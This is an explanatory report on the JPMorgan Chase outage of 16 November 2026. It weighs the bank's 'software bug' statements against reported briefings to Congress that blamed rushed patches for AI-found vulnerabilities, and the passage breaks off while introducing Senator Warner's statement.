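# The JPMorgan Chase outage of 16 November 2026 and the dispute over its cause

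## Background: the bank, its systems and the week of outages

On Monday 16 November 2026 a fault at JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, delayed its customers' transactions and held up some at other banks. The bank blamed a software bug. A day later The Washington Sun published an article about the week's outages. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises it as reporting that Wall Street executives and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, had told Congress that the outages came from rushed fixes for security flaws that artificial intelligence (AI) had found. Both accounts could be true, because a rushed fix can itself contain a bug, but whether that happened at JPMorgan Chase is an open question.

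### The bank

JPMorgan Chase uses two brand names. J.P. Morgan mainly serves companies, governments and wealthy clients, while Chase is the bank with branches, debit cards and a phone app. JPMorganChase's *Annual Report 2025* put the whole firm's assets at $4.4 trillion, and Xinhua's *U.S. banks post mixed Q3 results* (2026) still ranked it the largest US bank by assets in October.

In April 2026, Marianne Lake, who runs the consumer business, counted 86.6 million consumers and 7.4 million small businesses as customers in *Letter to Shareholders* (Lake, 2026). That is roughly one consumer for every four people in the United States. Chase has more than 5,000 branches, but about 75 million customers use its website or app. About 80% of its consumers call it their main bank, which usually means they receive their wages and pay their rent through it. Customers made $7 trillion in payments in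 2025, an average of about $19 billion a day, or $800 million an hour.

More than 32 million Chase customers let other companies' apps, such as budgeting tools, read their account data. By Lake's figures, those apps query the bank over 700 times a second. A fault in the bank's internal systems can therefore affect those apps too.

### From a Chase account to another bank

Suppose a Chase customer wants to send $200 to a friend who banks at Bank of America. The customer opens the Chase app, picks the friend's phone number and taps "send". The app, which holds no money itself, only passes the instruction over the internet to Chase's computers.

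Before anything leaves the bank, those computers confirm that the person using the app is the customer and screen the payment for fraud. Then they check the account ledger, the bank's master record of what every account holds. If the $200 is there, the ledger deducts it from the customer's balance or sets it aside. Many other services also depend on the ledger, including balance checks and cash machine withdrawals.

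The instruction must then reach Bank of America through a payment network, which is a shared set of rules and message formats with central computers that route each message. For small sums between friends, the network is often Zelle. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) described Zelle as the system major US banks use to let customers send money to friends and family almost instantly. Early Warning Services, an Arizona company, owns and runs Zelle. The company is owned by a group of financial institutions that includes JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Bank of America, Truist, Capital One, U.S. Bank and PNC. JPMorgan Chase therefore partly owns Zelle as well as using it, but the bank's computers are separate from the network's, and one set can fail while the other works.

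Zelle matches the friend's phone number to an account at Bank of America and passes the message on. Bank of America runs its own checks and adds $200 to the friend's balance, usually within minutes. Often no money has moved between the two banks yet. Chase owes Bank of America the $200, and the banks settle that debt later, along with many other payments, through a separate system.

If Chase's computers run slowly, the message leaves late or not at all, and the friend sees an unchanged balance even though every computer at Bank of America is working. If the friend pays the Chase customer, Bank of America can send its message on time, but the payment is not complete until Chase accepts it and enters it in the ledger. KIRO 7's *Glitch at JPMorgan Chase ripples across U.S. banking industry* (2026) also noted that a bottleneck at one bank can delay transactions at the institutions that do business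 with it. A payment from Bank of America to Wells Fargo does not pass through Chase, so a slowdown at Chase should not delay it.

Wages and many bills go through an older network, the Automated Clearing House, which gathers payments into batches. Card purchases go through the card companies' networks. In each case the banks at both ends still have to update their ledgers, so the same argument about delays applies.

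A fault of this kind tends to delay payments rather than lose them, partly by design. If Chase sends a message and gets no reply, it cannot tell whether the payment failed or only the reply did, and sending the message again might pay the recipient twice. Payment systems therefore give each payment its own reference number, and a bank will normally hold a payment in doubt until the records at both ends agree. Meanwhile, the customer sees the payment stuck on "pending".

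The delays can also outlast the fault. In a hypothetical example, 900 payments arrive every second at a system that can process 1,000, and a fault cuts its capacity to 800. The queue then grows by 100 payments a second and reaches 360,000 after an hour. Once engineers restore full capacity, the system can clear only 100 payments a second from the backlog, so it needs another hour to catch up. Customers can therefore still be waiting well after the bank has truthfully announced a repair.

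### Bugs, patches and triggers

"Bug" is the least precise word in the dispute. A software bug is an error in a program that makes it behave wrongly, regardless of when or how the error got there. A programmer may have written it that morning or twenty years earlier. An old bug can be harmless until an unusual date or an unusual amount of traffic causes the program to run the faulty code.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, for instance to read private data or take control of a machine. Many bugs are not vulnerabilities. An error that prints the wrong date on a bank statement, for example, doesn't help an attacker. A program with a serious vulnerability may run perfectly for years, so people have to search for such flaws. Banks and others now search their own software with AI models, including Anthropic's Mythos family.

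A patch is a change to installed software, and in this dispute usually one that closes a vulnerability. A patch can have bugs of its own, and even a correct patch can break another program that relied on the old behaviour. The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026) attributed this risk to the complexity of the patched systems.

If a change goes wrong, engineers can try a rollback, which returns the system to the version it ran before. This is often the fastest fix, but it reopens any vulnerability the patch had closed. It also does not repair the data. A bank that has processed payments all morning on the new version cannot simply restore its ledger to Sunday night, because it would lose the record of those payments.

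On-premises systems run on machines in the bank's own data centres, while cloud systems run on computing rented from a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. JPMorgan Chase uses more than one approach. Lake describes the platform behind its European consumer business as "cloud-native", meaning it was built for the cloud from the start. For on-premises machines, the bank has to install patches itself and has much of the choice of when to do it. It did not necessarily write the software being patched, because data centres contain many products from other companies, including the small programs built into the hardware.

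The most important distinction for judging the two accounts is between an outage's immediate cause and its trigger. The immediate cause is the fault that directly stopped the service, such as a bug. The trigger is the event that introduced the fault or set it off, such as a patch, a rise in load or a hardware failure.

Suppose a family learns that burglars can easily pick its make of front-door lock (a vulnerability) and gets a locksmith to fit a new one the same afternoon (a patch). The new bolt is a few millimetres too long for the hole in the frame, so that evening the door will not shut. The locksmith says the bolt is too long, while a neighbour says the family rushed the job. Both are right, because the long bolt is the immediate cause and the change of lock is the trigger. No burglar came near the house. Putting the old lock back (a rollback) would let the door shut, but burglars could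 pick the lock again.

The same fault could occur even if the family had never replaced the lock. If the bolt had always been a tight fit, a wet week could swell the frame until the bolt no longer fit. The locksmith would still say that the bolt was too long for the hole, and that answer alone would not show whether the trigger was a new lock or the rain. Similarly, a bank's report of a software bug does not by itself show whether the trigger was a change to the software or a change in the conditions it ran under.

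### The week of 12 to 17 November

The Chase fault came on the fifth day of a run of failures at well-known organisations. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine of these failures by date. On Thursday 12 November, Microsoft 365, the office package that includes Outlook email, went down around the world for about a day. On Friday 13 November, a technical problem led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to halt flights nationwide for more than four hours. The problem occurred at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*. Workday, which supplies payroll and staffing software, and Anthropic also had outages that day. On Monday 16 November, while Chase customers were waiting for their payments, a system outage of about an hour and a half at United Airlines delayed departures. On Tuesday 17 November, several Apple services failed, including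 iCloud and Apple Pay, and Marriott's hotel customers had trouble signing in. News organisations also reported that day that NSANet, the classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA), had failed, but accounts differed on how severe the failure was. *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) reported that the network was offline, and cited an unnamed defence official for which network it was. A source quoted in *NSA Net, agency’s classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) said that it was still working intermittently. The NSA itself acknowledged only "temporary degradation" that affected some internal systems, and did not name the network. The briefing report came out the same day.

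## Establishing what stopped working on 16 November, and for whom

Most of the evidence suggests that Bank of America and Wells Fargo did not break down on the same afternoon as Chase, although many early headlines on 16 November gave the impression that they had. This matters to the dispute over the cause because failures at all three banks would make a shared trigger, such as a patch to a product that all three use, look much more likely.

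### The timeline

All times are Eastern. A time is "documented" if a source gives the time of the event itself, and "inferred" if it comes from a publication time, a time zone conversion or the ID number of a social media post. Much of the early evidence comes from Downdetector, a website where people report trouble with online services.

- About noon, documented: complaints about Chase and several other banks began on Downdetector, according to Verbalaitis (2026), in *U.S. Hit By Another Massive Outage as Major Banks Go Down*. The start time in TMZ's *Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and U.S. Bank Users All Reporting* (2026) is 9 a.m., which agrees if TMZ meant Pacific time, as it does in its timestamps.
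- 12:48 p.m., inferred: Chase's support account on X told a customer that the bank was working on "an issue with online banking". Inquisitr's *Chase works to fix online banking issue as reports pass 3,400* (2026) quotes the reply without a time, but X encodes the time of posting in each post's identifying number.
- Soon after 1 p.m., inferred: complaints about Chase passed 3,400. Inquisitr took this from the San Francisco Chronicle, which put it soon after 10 a.m., almost certainly Pacific time.
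- Shortly after 1:30 p.m., documented: the figure reached nearly 4,500, according to Gioino (2026), in *Days after Microsoft and the FAA went dark, Chase and Wells Fargo*.
- By 1:58 p.m., inferred: Chase customers were having trouble at cash machines and in branches. Inquisitr published the Chronicle's account of this at that time.
- About 2 p.m., documented: complaints about Chase peaked at nearly 5,000, a Forbes figure that Dina (2026), in *Chase blames a software bug for Monday’s US online banking outages*, repeated.
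- By 2:42 p.m., inferred: the bank had told reporters that a "technical issue" was slowing some transactions. Verbalaitis published the statement at that time.
- 3:57 p.m., inferred from the post's number: Chase blamed a software bug in a post on X and said it was working to resolve the problem by the end of the day. An Associated Press (AP) story that Bussewitz and Sweet updated at 3:43 p.m. has no mention of a bug, which fits.
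- 7:23 p.m., inferred: the bank was still working on the problem, judging by a later version of Bussewitz and Sweet's story.
- 8:29 p.m., inferred: Chase's systems were coming back online, judging by the last update to Mack, Casiano and Curto (2026), in *JPMorgan Chase systems recovering following hourslong nationwide technical outage*.
- Monday evening, documented but without an hour: a JPMorgan spokesperson confirmed that transaction processing was back to normal, according to Free Press Journal's *JPMorgan Chase 'Resolves' Technical Outage That Delayed Customer Transactions*.

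The time the outage began is its least certain detail. Customers complain only once they notice a problem, so the fault may have begun some time before noon. Gioino places the first complaints in the morning, without giving an hour. Comparing the outage with the bank's log of software changes requires the actual starting time, which the bank's public statements did not include.

It is also unclear when the disruption ended. Journalists update stories for many reasons, so a story timestamped 7:23 p.m. may describe the situation at six. Engineers may have repaired the fault well before processing returned to normal, because the bank would have had a backlog to clear. The disruption probably lasted about eight hours, but it could have lasted a few hours longer.

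### What the complaint figures measure

Two of the Downdetector figures for Chase look contradictory. The peak was nearly 5,000 at about 2 p.m., but Gioino reported that the count had passed 20,000 by 2:22 p.m. Most likely, 5,000 was the highest reading for one short interval on Downdetector's chart and 20,000 was a running total. Several readings between 3,000 and 5,000 would add up to 20,000.

Neither figure is a count of affected customers. Even 5,000 complaints are only about one for every 17,000 of Chase's consumer customers. Most people with a stuck payment do not report it on another company's website, and many customers had no reason to use the bank that afternoon. The figures are also inflated when one person complains twice or blames the wrong company, and when news of an outage sends more people to the site. Nobody knows what proportion of affected customers complained, so the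 number affected cannot be reliably estimated from the complaints.

Such sites can also display a warning after very few reports. In September 2026, *Is Chase down?*, a page on another tracking site, Outage.Report, displayed "Possible problems" after two signals from users in an hour. The newest comment on the page complained that a branch had closed on the Friday before a holiday.

A sudden rise from a low level is still good evidence that something went wrong, and roughly when. The complaints also suggest what customers noticed. In The Hill's breakdown, which Dina repeated, 52% of complaints were about balances and transactions, 21% about web log-ins and 17% about transfers. Gioino and Inquisitr both reported that log-ins had been the most common complaint earlier in the afternoon. Log-ins may have recovered first, or more customers may have managed to log in and then found that their balances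 would not load.

These percentages do not measure how badly each service failed, because a customer who cannot log in also cannot see a balance or make a transfer online, but may report only one of those problems.

### The services at Chase

Some customers could open the Chase app but saw a notice at the top that read, "Some services aren't available. We're working on them. Please try back later." For them, the problem was in the systems behind the app. Others could not log in. In a Reddit discussion that the Chronicle cited, customers in several states described blocked access or unusual screens asking them to prove their identity.

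For transfers, the bank acknowledged only that some transactions were "taking longer than usual". Silverman and Skinner (2026) reported in *Are Chase, Wells Fargo down?* that some people could not withdraw or transfer money at all, but did not specify which bank each complaint concerned. A customer cannot easily tell a transfer that is several hours late from one that has failed.

The problems with ATM cards are better documented. The New York Times reported, and Dina summarised, social media posts in which Chase customers said their cards did not work. An AP photograph with Bussewitz and Sweet's story shows a woman trying unsuccessfully to use a drive-up cash machine at a Chase bank in Irving, Texas, that Monday.

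Branches also had trouble. Customers reported that they could not finish transactions at the counter, and some said staff had told them the problem was systemwide. *Bank customers, including Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, reporting issues accessing* (Ocasio, 2026) included a photograph of a sign on the door of a Chase branch. Gioino quoted a Reddit user who had not "been able to take a single client" at work, but the quotation does not identify the bank. Gioino also reported stronger evidence, a statement by the bank that the trouble had spread from its website and app to some branches.

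The outage also affected other companies' apps. According to Gioino, Plaid, which connects bank accounts to payment and budgeting apps, said that it was having trouble reaching Chase accounts but that its own network had no fault. Customers who tried to link or refresh a Chase account in those apps may have seen errors.

The range of services affected suggests that the fault was in an internal system that all of them use, such as the account ledger or something that connects to it. A fault in the website alone would not stop a teller from completing a transaction or a cash machine from paying out. This is an inference, because the bank did not say which system had failed.

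### People at other banks

Some of the people affected had no Chase account. A Bank of America customer waiting for a Zelle payment from a friend who banked with Chase would have seen no sign on the screen that the problem was at Chase, and would have suspected Bank of America or Zelle.

The bank's spokesman, Joe Evangelisti, acknowledged this effect, saying that other banks might have seen slow transactions "only to the extent that they were a party to a transaction with ...". In *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks*, Veiga (2026) wrote that the fault affected other banks "in a sense", because their customers' payments could slow down even though the banks' own services had no fault.

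The number of people in this position is unknown, but they could have been almost anywhere in the country. According to ABC News' *Some US banks reporting technical issues, delays with online transactions* (2026), more than 2,400 financial institutions use Zelle. ABC News also checked the website of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which runs several of the systems that move money between banks. The site listed all of these systems as operating normally, including the Federal Reserve's part of the Automated Clearing House, so a breakdown in them does not explain the delays.

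The table compares complaints about other institutions with evidence about those institutions' systems. The complaint figures come from Gioino and are for about 2 p.m. Bank of America's statement comes from EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Says Software Fault No Longer Delays Transactions* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting.

| Institution | Complaints | Evidence about its own systems |
|---|---|---|
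| Bank of America | About 2,000 | The bank said they were operating normally (EconoTimes) |
| U.S. Bank | About 1,000 | The bank said they were "not directly impacted", but that Zelle payments to or from another institution might be late (Bussewitz and Sweet) |
| Wells Fargo | About 1,000 | The bank did not confirm an outage, but its website had carried a notice about "technical issues" (ABC News) |
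| Citigroup | No figure | Its banking services were working, according to Bussewitz and Sweet, who did not quote the bank |
| Zelle | A rise, but no figure | Its operator, Early Warning Services, said the network was "fully operational" (Bussewitz and Sweet) |

Early Warning Services added that "an issue at the financial institutions" might be delaying payments for some of their customers. Neither it nor U.S. Bank named Chase, but both statements fit Chase's account that the fault was its own and that the delays spread through payments to or from Chase. Chase's admission is stronger evidence than the other banks' statements, because they had an interest in denying fault, while Chase had none in taking the blame for a problem that started elsewhere.

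Complaints about a bank do not prove that the bank failed, but they were often read that way on the day. The headline of CBS News' *Major U.S. banks report widespread service outages* (2026) attributes the reports to the banks, while the summary on the same page attributes them to customers. Fox Business first ran Mack and Casiano's *Banking users report trouble accessing online services for Chase, Bank of America* (2026), and by the evening had changed the headline to one about JPMorgan Chase alone. Scripps News similarly changed the headline of an AP story from *Customers at some of the nation's largest banks are reporting difficulty accessing* (2026) at 1:54 p.m. to *Technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online delays for other major banks* by 4:32 p.m.

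These headlines may have produced complaints. According to New York Post figures in Inquisitr, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together had about 800 complaints when Chase had just over 3,300, probably around 1 p.m. By 2 p.m. the combined total for the two banks had nearly quadrupled to about 3,000, while Chase's had risen by about half to nearly 5,000. More people may have noticed missing payments, or customers may have read that their bank was down and gone to Downdetector to check. TMZ had published its story, which named all three banks, at 1:20 p.m.

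The AP's and Fortune's reports on Bank of America can both be right. The AP found that the bank's services were working, while Gioino's article in Fortune listed it and Wells Fargo among the banks with spikes in outage reports. Gioino did not claim that Bank of America's systems had failed, and noted that Downdetector counts complaints, not confirmed outages. The bank later said that its systems were normal, which supports the AP's account.

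It is less clear whether Wells Fargo's services failed. Gioino wrote that they did, and the AP did not list the bank among those whose services it described as working. The number of complaints proves little, since U.S. Bank had about as many and said that its systems were not directly affected. The notice that ABC News found on the Wells Fargo website is better evidence, because it came from the bank. It might have referred to a small fault at Wells Fargo, or to payments that were late because of Chase, and the bank removed it without a public explanation. Wells Fargo therefore had some kind of technical issue that day, but its nature is unknown. For Capital One, which Gioino also described as having problems, the only evidence is the rise in complaints.

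### Access to accounts and funds

The bank told customers in its first statement, and again in the post at 3:57 p.m., that they "still have access to their accounts and funds". This did not match the experience of anyone who could not log in or whose card did not work at a cash machine.

The photograph from Texas shows only one failed attempt, and cash machines also break down on ordinary days. Posts on social media are hard to check. But the reports came from several states and through several news organisations, and they agree with the bank's admissions, including its statement in the same post that it was "taking longer than usual to service some customers".

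The coverage includes no reports of lost deposits, so it does not contradict the bank's assurance if the bank meant that the money was safe. Late payments would be expected from a fault of this kind. The assurance was wrong if it meant that every customer could reach their money, though most may have been able to by some route for most of the afternoon. The bank did not release hourly figures for successful log-ins and cash withdrawals, which would show whether they could.

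Free Press Journal later reported as fact that customers had kept access throughout, but the article offers no evidence beyond the bank's account, so it is not independent confirmation. Customers at a cash machine that would not pay out needed a more exact statement than the bank gave them. The bank's explanation of the cause was equally short, so it also deserves a careful reading.

### Refunds and fee waivers

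None of the coverage from 16 and 17 November mentions a refund, a fee waiver or any other compensation from JPMorgan Chase. The bank may still have refunded charges to individual customers who asked, as banks often do without announcing it.

Gioino recalled that Chase's online banking was down for more than a day in 2010 and that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, apologised publicly. The bank said then that it would refund late fees to customers who had missed payments because of the outage, if they called to ask. A similar offer in 2026 might not have helped a Bank of America customer who missed a bill while waiting for money from Chase, because the outage was not at that customer's own bank and Chase would have had no account to refund.

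## Reading the bank's own explanation

In its statements of 16 and 19 November, JPMorgan Chase blamed the outage on a software bug and denied an attack. It neither blamed a security patch nor ruled one out, though a reader could easily mistake its silence about a patch for a denial.

### How the wording changed

The bank's first explanation to reporters was "a technical issue", which could describe almost any failure. News 12's *Customers at some of the nation's largest banks are reporting difficulty* (2026) probably included it by 2:12 p.m., half an hour before Verbalaitis published it. By 3:43 p.m. the bank had also denied a cyberattack, though it had not yet named a fault. Bussewitz and Sweet reported the denial in paraphrase, without a direct quote.

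The bank then gave a more detailed explanation in two versions. Chase posted one on X at about 3:57 p.m., and Dina reproduced it in full. Evangelisti, the bank's spokesman, gave the other, which Bussewitz and Sweet quoted in the 7:23 p.m. version of their story. It is unclear whether he spoke before or after the post went up.

| | First statement | Post on X | Evangelisti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | "a technical issue" | "a software bug in on-premise hardware systems" | "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system" |
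| Attack | Not in the quoted words | "no evidence this is cyber-related" | "it is not cyber-related" |
| Other banks | Not in the quoted words | "may have been impacted" where Chase was party to a transaction | Affected "only to the extent" that they were dealing with Chase |
| Repair | "as quickly as possible" | "by the end of the day today" | Not in the quoted words |

The last row adds a promise of a repair by a certain hour. Companies don't usually make such a promise until their engineers have something they expect to work, so by about 4 p.m. the engineers had probably found the failing software or a way around it. The promise doesn't show what they planned to do. They could have been preparing a rollback, writing a correction, restarting machines or moving the work to spare ones.

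When the bank confirmed on Monday evening that processing was back to normal, it gave no new detail about the cause in EconoTimes' account.

### "A software bug"

Taken at face value, these words rule out an outage in which every program worked correctly, such as one caused by a power cut, a severed cable or a technician typing the wrong command. They give the immediate cause but not what triggered it, so they would fit a faulty security patch, a routine update or an old bug set off by Monday's traffic.

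Both versions of the bank's explanation describe an issue "related to" a software bug, which is looser than saying a bug caused it. If a disk failed and the program that should have switched to a spare contained an error, the bank could truthfully describe the outage as related to a software bug, even though a hardware failure triggered it. People also use "bug" loosely for a wrong setting, or for two programs that stop working together after one changes. The bank did not say how strictly it was using the word.

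### "On-premise hardware"

The reference to on-premises machines suggests that the outage did not originate with a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. This mattered on 16 November because Microsoft had suffered a large outage four days earlier, and customers might have suspected a link. But the reference only indicates where the fault occurred, which does not establish who wrote the software.

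A software bug in a "hardware system" could mean at least two things. EconoTimes took it to mean software running on the bank's own hardware, which would cover nearly every program in its data centres. The bank might have meant firmware, the small programs built into equipment such as storage units and network switches. The equipment's manufacturer normally writes and patches firmware, so in that case the bug was probably in another company's code. If the bank meant any software on its own machines, the bug could as easily have been in code that its own programmers wrote.

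The difference between "system" and "systems" may also matter. A single failing system suggests one machine or platform. Several systems failing together would suggest a shared cause, which could be a new patch, but could also be an old bug in the same product or a burst of traffic that reached them all. The plural may just be loose drafting, and it can't support much of a conclusion either way.

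### "Not cyber-related"

Evangelisti stated flatly that "it is not cyber-related". The wording on X, "no evidence", describes only what an investigation has found so far, and four hours after the first complaints it cannot have got very far. Intruders usually try to hide, so finding no trace of one by mid-afternoon is useful to engineers but doesn't yet make them certain.

The difference between the post and Evangelisti's statement may not reflect a change of mind, since two people may have worded the same finding differently. Any change during the evening would have been towards more confidence if the post came first, or more caution if Evangelisti spoke first, but the order is unknown. It is safer to credit the bank with the weaker claim, that it had found no evidence of an attack by the time of the post.

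The meaning of "cyber-related" matters more for the dispute, and the bank did not define the term. The bank may have meant only that nobody had attacked it, which could be true even if a security patch had failed. Or it may have meant that the outage had nothing to do with cybersecurity, including the work of closing vulnerabilities, which a failed security patch would contradict.

The narrow sense is more likely. Within minutes of the first reports, officials from the Treasury and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, were calling banks to check that the problem was contained and was not a "cyber-related incident". An unnamed person described the calls to Reuters, whose story Claims Journal ran as *JPMorgan, Visa, Mastercard Say Third-Party Vendors Targeted in Cyberattack* (2026). People who ask that in the first minutes of an outage want to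 know whether someone is attacking the banks, not which kind of maintenance went wrong. A bank whose patch had just failed could therefore have honestly told them that the incident was not cyber-related.

US officials later treated the two ideas as compatible when discussing the wider run of outages. They insisted there was no evidence of cyberattacks, according to ABC News' *JPMorganChase, Mastercard, Visa report cyberattack on third-party service providers* (2026). ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that within days officials were blaming the outages on security fixes.

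Some coverage overstated the bank's denial. EconoTimes wrote that JPMorgan had said there was "no cybersecurity connection", and Free Press Journal wrote that the bank had "ruled out cybersecurity involvement". Readers of only those summaries could reasonably conclude that the bank had excluded a failed security patch, but its statements on X and through Evangelisti did not exclude one.

### "Not a systemic issue"

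In banking, a systemic problem is one that threatens the whole financial system. Chase branch staff reportedly told customers that the trouble was "systemwide", presumably meaning that it affected all of Chase, so they did not contradict the bank.

JPMorgan Chase was claiming that other banks' systems had not failed too. It could not inspect those systems, so it was in a worse position to judge them than its own. Still, the statements from Bank of America, U.S. Bank and Zelle's operator support the claim.

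We can infer little about the trigger from the bank's phrase "not a systemic issue". If a supplier had sent the same faulty patch to ten banks and only JPMorgan Chase had installed it by Monday, the outage would still have been confined to one bank that day. The phrase would have been a fair description of the outage, even though the other nine banks were at risk. The trigger could also have been something that existed only at JPMorgan Chase.

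### The statement of 19 November

The bank mentioned the outage again on Thursday 19 November, when it disclosed that attackers had targeted its service providers. It believed the attackers had reached marketing data, which might include some customers' names and email addresses. A spokesperson said the attacks had "no connection" to the service disruption earlier that week.

The bank's denial addressed an obvious suspicion that the outage was linked to the data theft. Claims Journal reported that an extortion group called n0n claimed on 16 November, the day of the outage, to hold records about the bank's cardholders. The bank did not disclose when the theft took place, but a theft of email addresses from an outside marketing supplier would not normally slow down payments. The group posted similar claims about Visa and Mastercard the same day, and both companies said their own payment systems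 were unaffected. The shared date is therefore weak evidence of a link.

By then the theory that patches were to blame was well known. The briefing report had appeared two days earlier, and on the evening of 18 November Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) had linked the disruptions, including those to bank accounts, to companies' efforts to fix vulnerabilities. In the words that ABC News and Claims Journal quoted, the bank denied only a connection with the attack on its suppliers. It might have been expected to deny that a patch was involved too, if it could. But the announcement was about stolen marketing data, and the bank had little reason to return to Monday's fault.

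The bank may add to its 19 November press statement when its executives answer investors' questions or when it files reports with regulators.

### What the bank left out

The statements of 16 and 19 November, as news organisations quoted them, omit most of what an engineer would ask about first:

- **Which system failed.** The bank did not say whether it was the account ledger or something else.
- **Whose software contained the bug.** It could have been the bank's own or a supplier's.
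- **How old the bug was.** An error that had been there for ten years would need a different trigger from one that arrived that weekend.
- **Whether anyone had just changed the system.** This is the most important omission for the dispute. Even a "yes" would leave open whether the change was a security patch or ordinary maintenance.
- **Whether engineers used a rollback.** If undoing a recent change restored the service, that change was very probably the trigger.
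- **Whether the repair was permanent.** Restarting a machine can bring a service back while the bug remains.

The bank had good reasons for saying so little, and "a software bug" may have been all it could responsibly say at 4 p.m. It was answering regulators, reporters and millions of customers while its engineers were still working. The OCC also wanted to know what banks were telling customers, according to an industry executive in Claims Journal's story. Engineers can often see which program is failing long before they know why, and a bank that guesses at the trigger may have to retract the guess or wrongly blame a supplier.

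Security is another reason for a bank to say little about an outage. If it names the product that failed, it tells attackers what it runs, and if it adds that it removed a security patch to restore service, they also learn that a known vulnerability is open again. A bank would therefore have more reason to stay silent if a patch had failed, as the briefing report described, than if an old bug had surfaced.

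Neither reason fully explains the bank's vagueness about a recent change. The bank could have said that the outage followed "a software update" without naming the product or its purpose, and attackers would have learned little from that. Time pressure is also a weaker explanation on 19 November than on the afternoon of the outage, although an investigation may still have been under way. The bank also had an interest in the vaguer wording, because a bug sounds more like bad luck, and less like the result of somebody's decision, than a failed update does.

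The strength of the bank's silence as evidence against a patch depends on how likely the bank would have been to mention one if it had existed. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader initially thinks a patch is as likely as not, and that a bank in this position would keep quiet about a failed patch nine times out of ten and would never deny one that did not exist. Out of 200 such outages, 100 would involve a patch, and the bank would stay silent about it in 90 of them. It would also stay silent in all 100 outages without a patch. A patch would therefore be behind 90 of the 190 silent cases, or about 47%, so the reader should barely change their initial estimate of 50%.

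## Assessing the reported briefings to Congress

The briefing report is fairly good evidence that some bank executives privately blamed security patches for the outages, but much weaker evidence about Chase. Many outlets repeated the report, and it is easy to mistake those repeats for separate sources.

### What The Washington Sun reported

Jeff Stein's article appeared on the evening of Tuesday 17 November, the day after the Chase outage. Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) quotes it at length. Stein reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that attempts to fix vulnerabilities found by AI were to blame for "this week's widespread tech outages". He cited three unnamed sources "familiar with the private conversations". According to the summary in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes for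 AI-found flaws* (Stanciuc, 2026), the sources also said that the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed the systems.

An unnamed congressional official gave the fullest explanation. The official said AI models were finding "massive vulnerabilities", which made patching more urgent, and organisations were pushing through "a lot of patches all at once", which was "more than the system was designed for". "The system" could mean a bank's computers, which the patching would have overloaded, or the procedure staff use to test and install patches, in which case they would have had no time to test properly.

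This account passed through several people before Stein published it. Engineers tell their executives what they think went wrong, the executives tell members of Congress, and someone "familiar with" the conversation, who may not have been present, tells a reporter. At any of these steps, someone can honestly misreport "a patch may have contributed" as "patches caused it."

Having three sources makes it less likely that somebody invented or misheard the claim. But all three may have been describing the same meeting, and the congressional official may have been one of the three. The sources could confirm what the executives said, but not that it was correct, unless they had also seen the technical findings.

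### Whether the executives meant Chase

Neither Slashdot's extract nor Stanciuc's summary names the executives, their banks or the members of Congress they spoke to. Slashdot's headline and the web address of Stein's article both refer to "Bank CEOs", but the quoted text refers more broadly to "Wall Street executives", which could include heads of technology or people at firms that are not banks. The extract mentions JPMorgan Chase only as one of the banks that on Monday had publicly blamed "software-related bugs".

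Who the speakers were matters because few people outside JPMorgan Chase could have known what triggered its outage. If the bank's own head of technology told a senator that a patch had brought down Chase's systems, that would nearly settle the question. An executive at another bank might instead have said that systems kept failing because everyone was rushing out patches. That executive would know about patching at their own bank but would be guessing about Chase. Stein's main claim would fairly summarize either conversation.

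It would also fit a conversation in which JPMorgan's executives spoke about the industry in general. Asked about a week of outages, they could have described the pressure to patch without explaining their own outage on Monday.

The unidentified executives had some reason to favour this explanation. A bank that broke something while closing vulnerabilities sounds more responsible than one that neglected an old system, and this explanation shifts some of the blame to AI. They also had reason to be careful, because regulators were already asking banks about the outage and could compare their answers.

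*Banks, Flights, Spy Networks* (Gatz, 2026) reports that an unnamed source, speaking specifically about Chase, told CNN the outage was neither cloud-related nor a cyberattack. Its account of the source's remarks does not mention a patch.

### One article and its repeats

By the next day the story was on several other websites. Slashdot reproduced paragraphs from it. Tangermann summarised it under a headline in which banks and the NSA "admit" that AI caused the outages. Stanciuc also summarised it, noting that The Next Web had not independently verified it. Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026), in Fortune, cited it alongside new reporting. Slashdot, Tangermann and Stanciuc added no sources of their own, so if Stein's sources were wrong, all three were too.

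A reader might start out thinking that a patch is as likely as not to have caused the outage, and judge that an article like Stein's is four times as likely to appear if a patch was to blame. After reading the article, the reader should put the odds of a patch at 4 to 1, or 80%. A second article of the same quality, based on different witnesses, would multiply the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. Treating Stein's article and four mentions of it as five independent reports would give odds of 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. The correct figure is still 80%, because the other outlets would have repeated the article whether or not it was true.

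Some of the articles that repeated the claim also made it sound firmer. Stein's sources were people who knew about the conversations, but Tangermann described them as "Wall Street and National Security Agency sources", which places them inside the organisations that had the outages. His headline also says AI "caused" the outages, though in Stein's account AI found the flaws and organisations then rushed to fix them. The headline on Stanciuc's page says banks and the NSA "reportedly" blame patches, but the version shown when the link is shared on social media omits "reportedly".

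Readers can avoid double counting by checking each article for the person who spoke to its reporter. Forlini's source worked for Senator Mark Warner.

### Senator Warner and his office

Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, published his own account on 17 November. *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Network Outages* (2026) opens by acknowledging public concern about outages at banks, technology companies and government systems.

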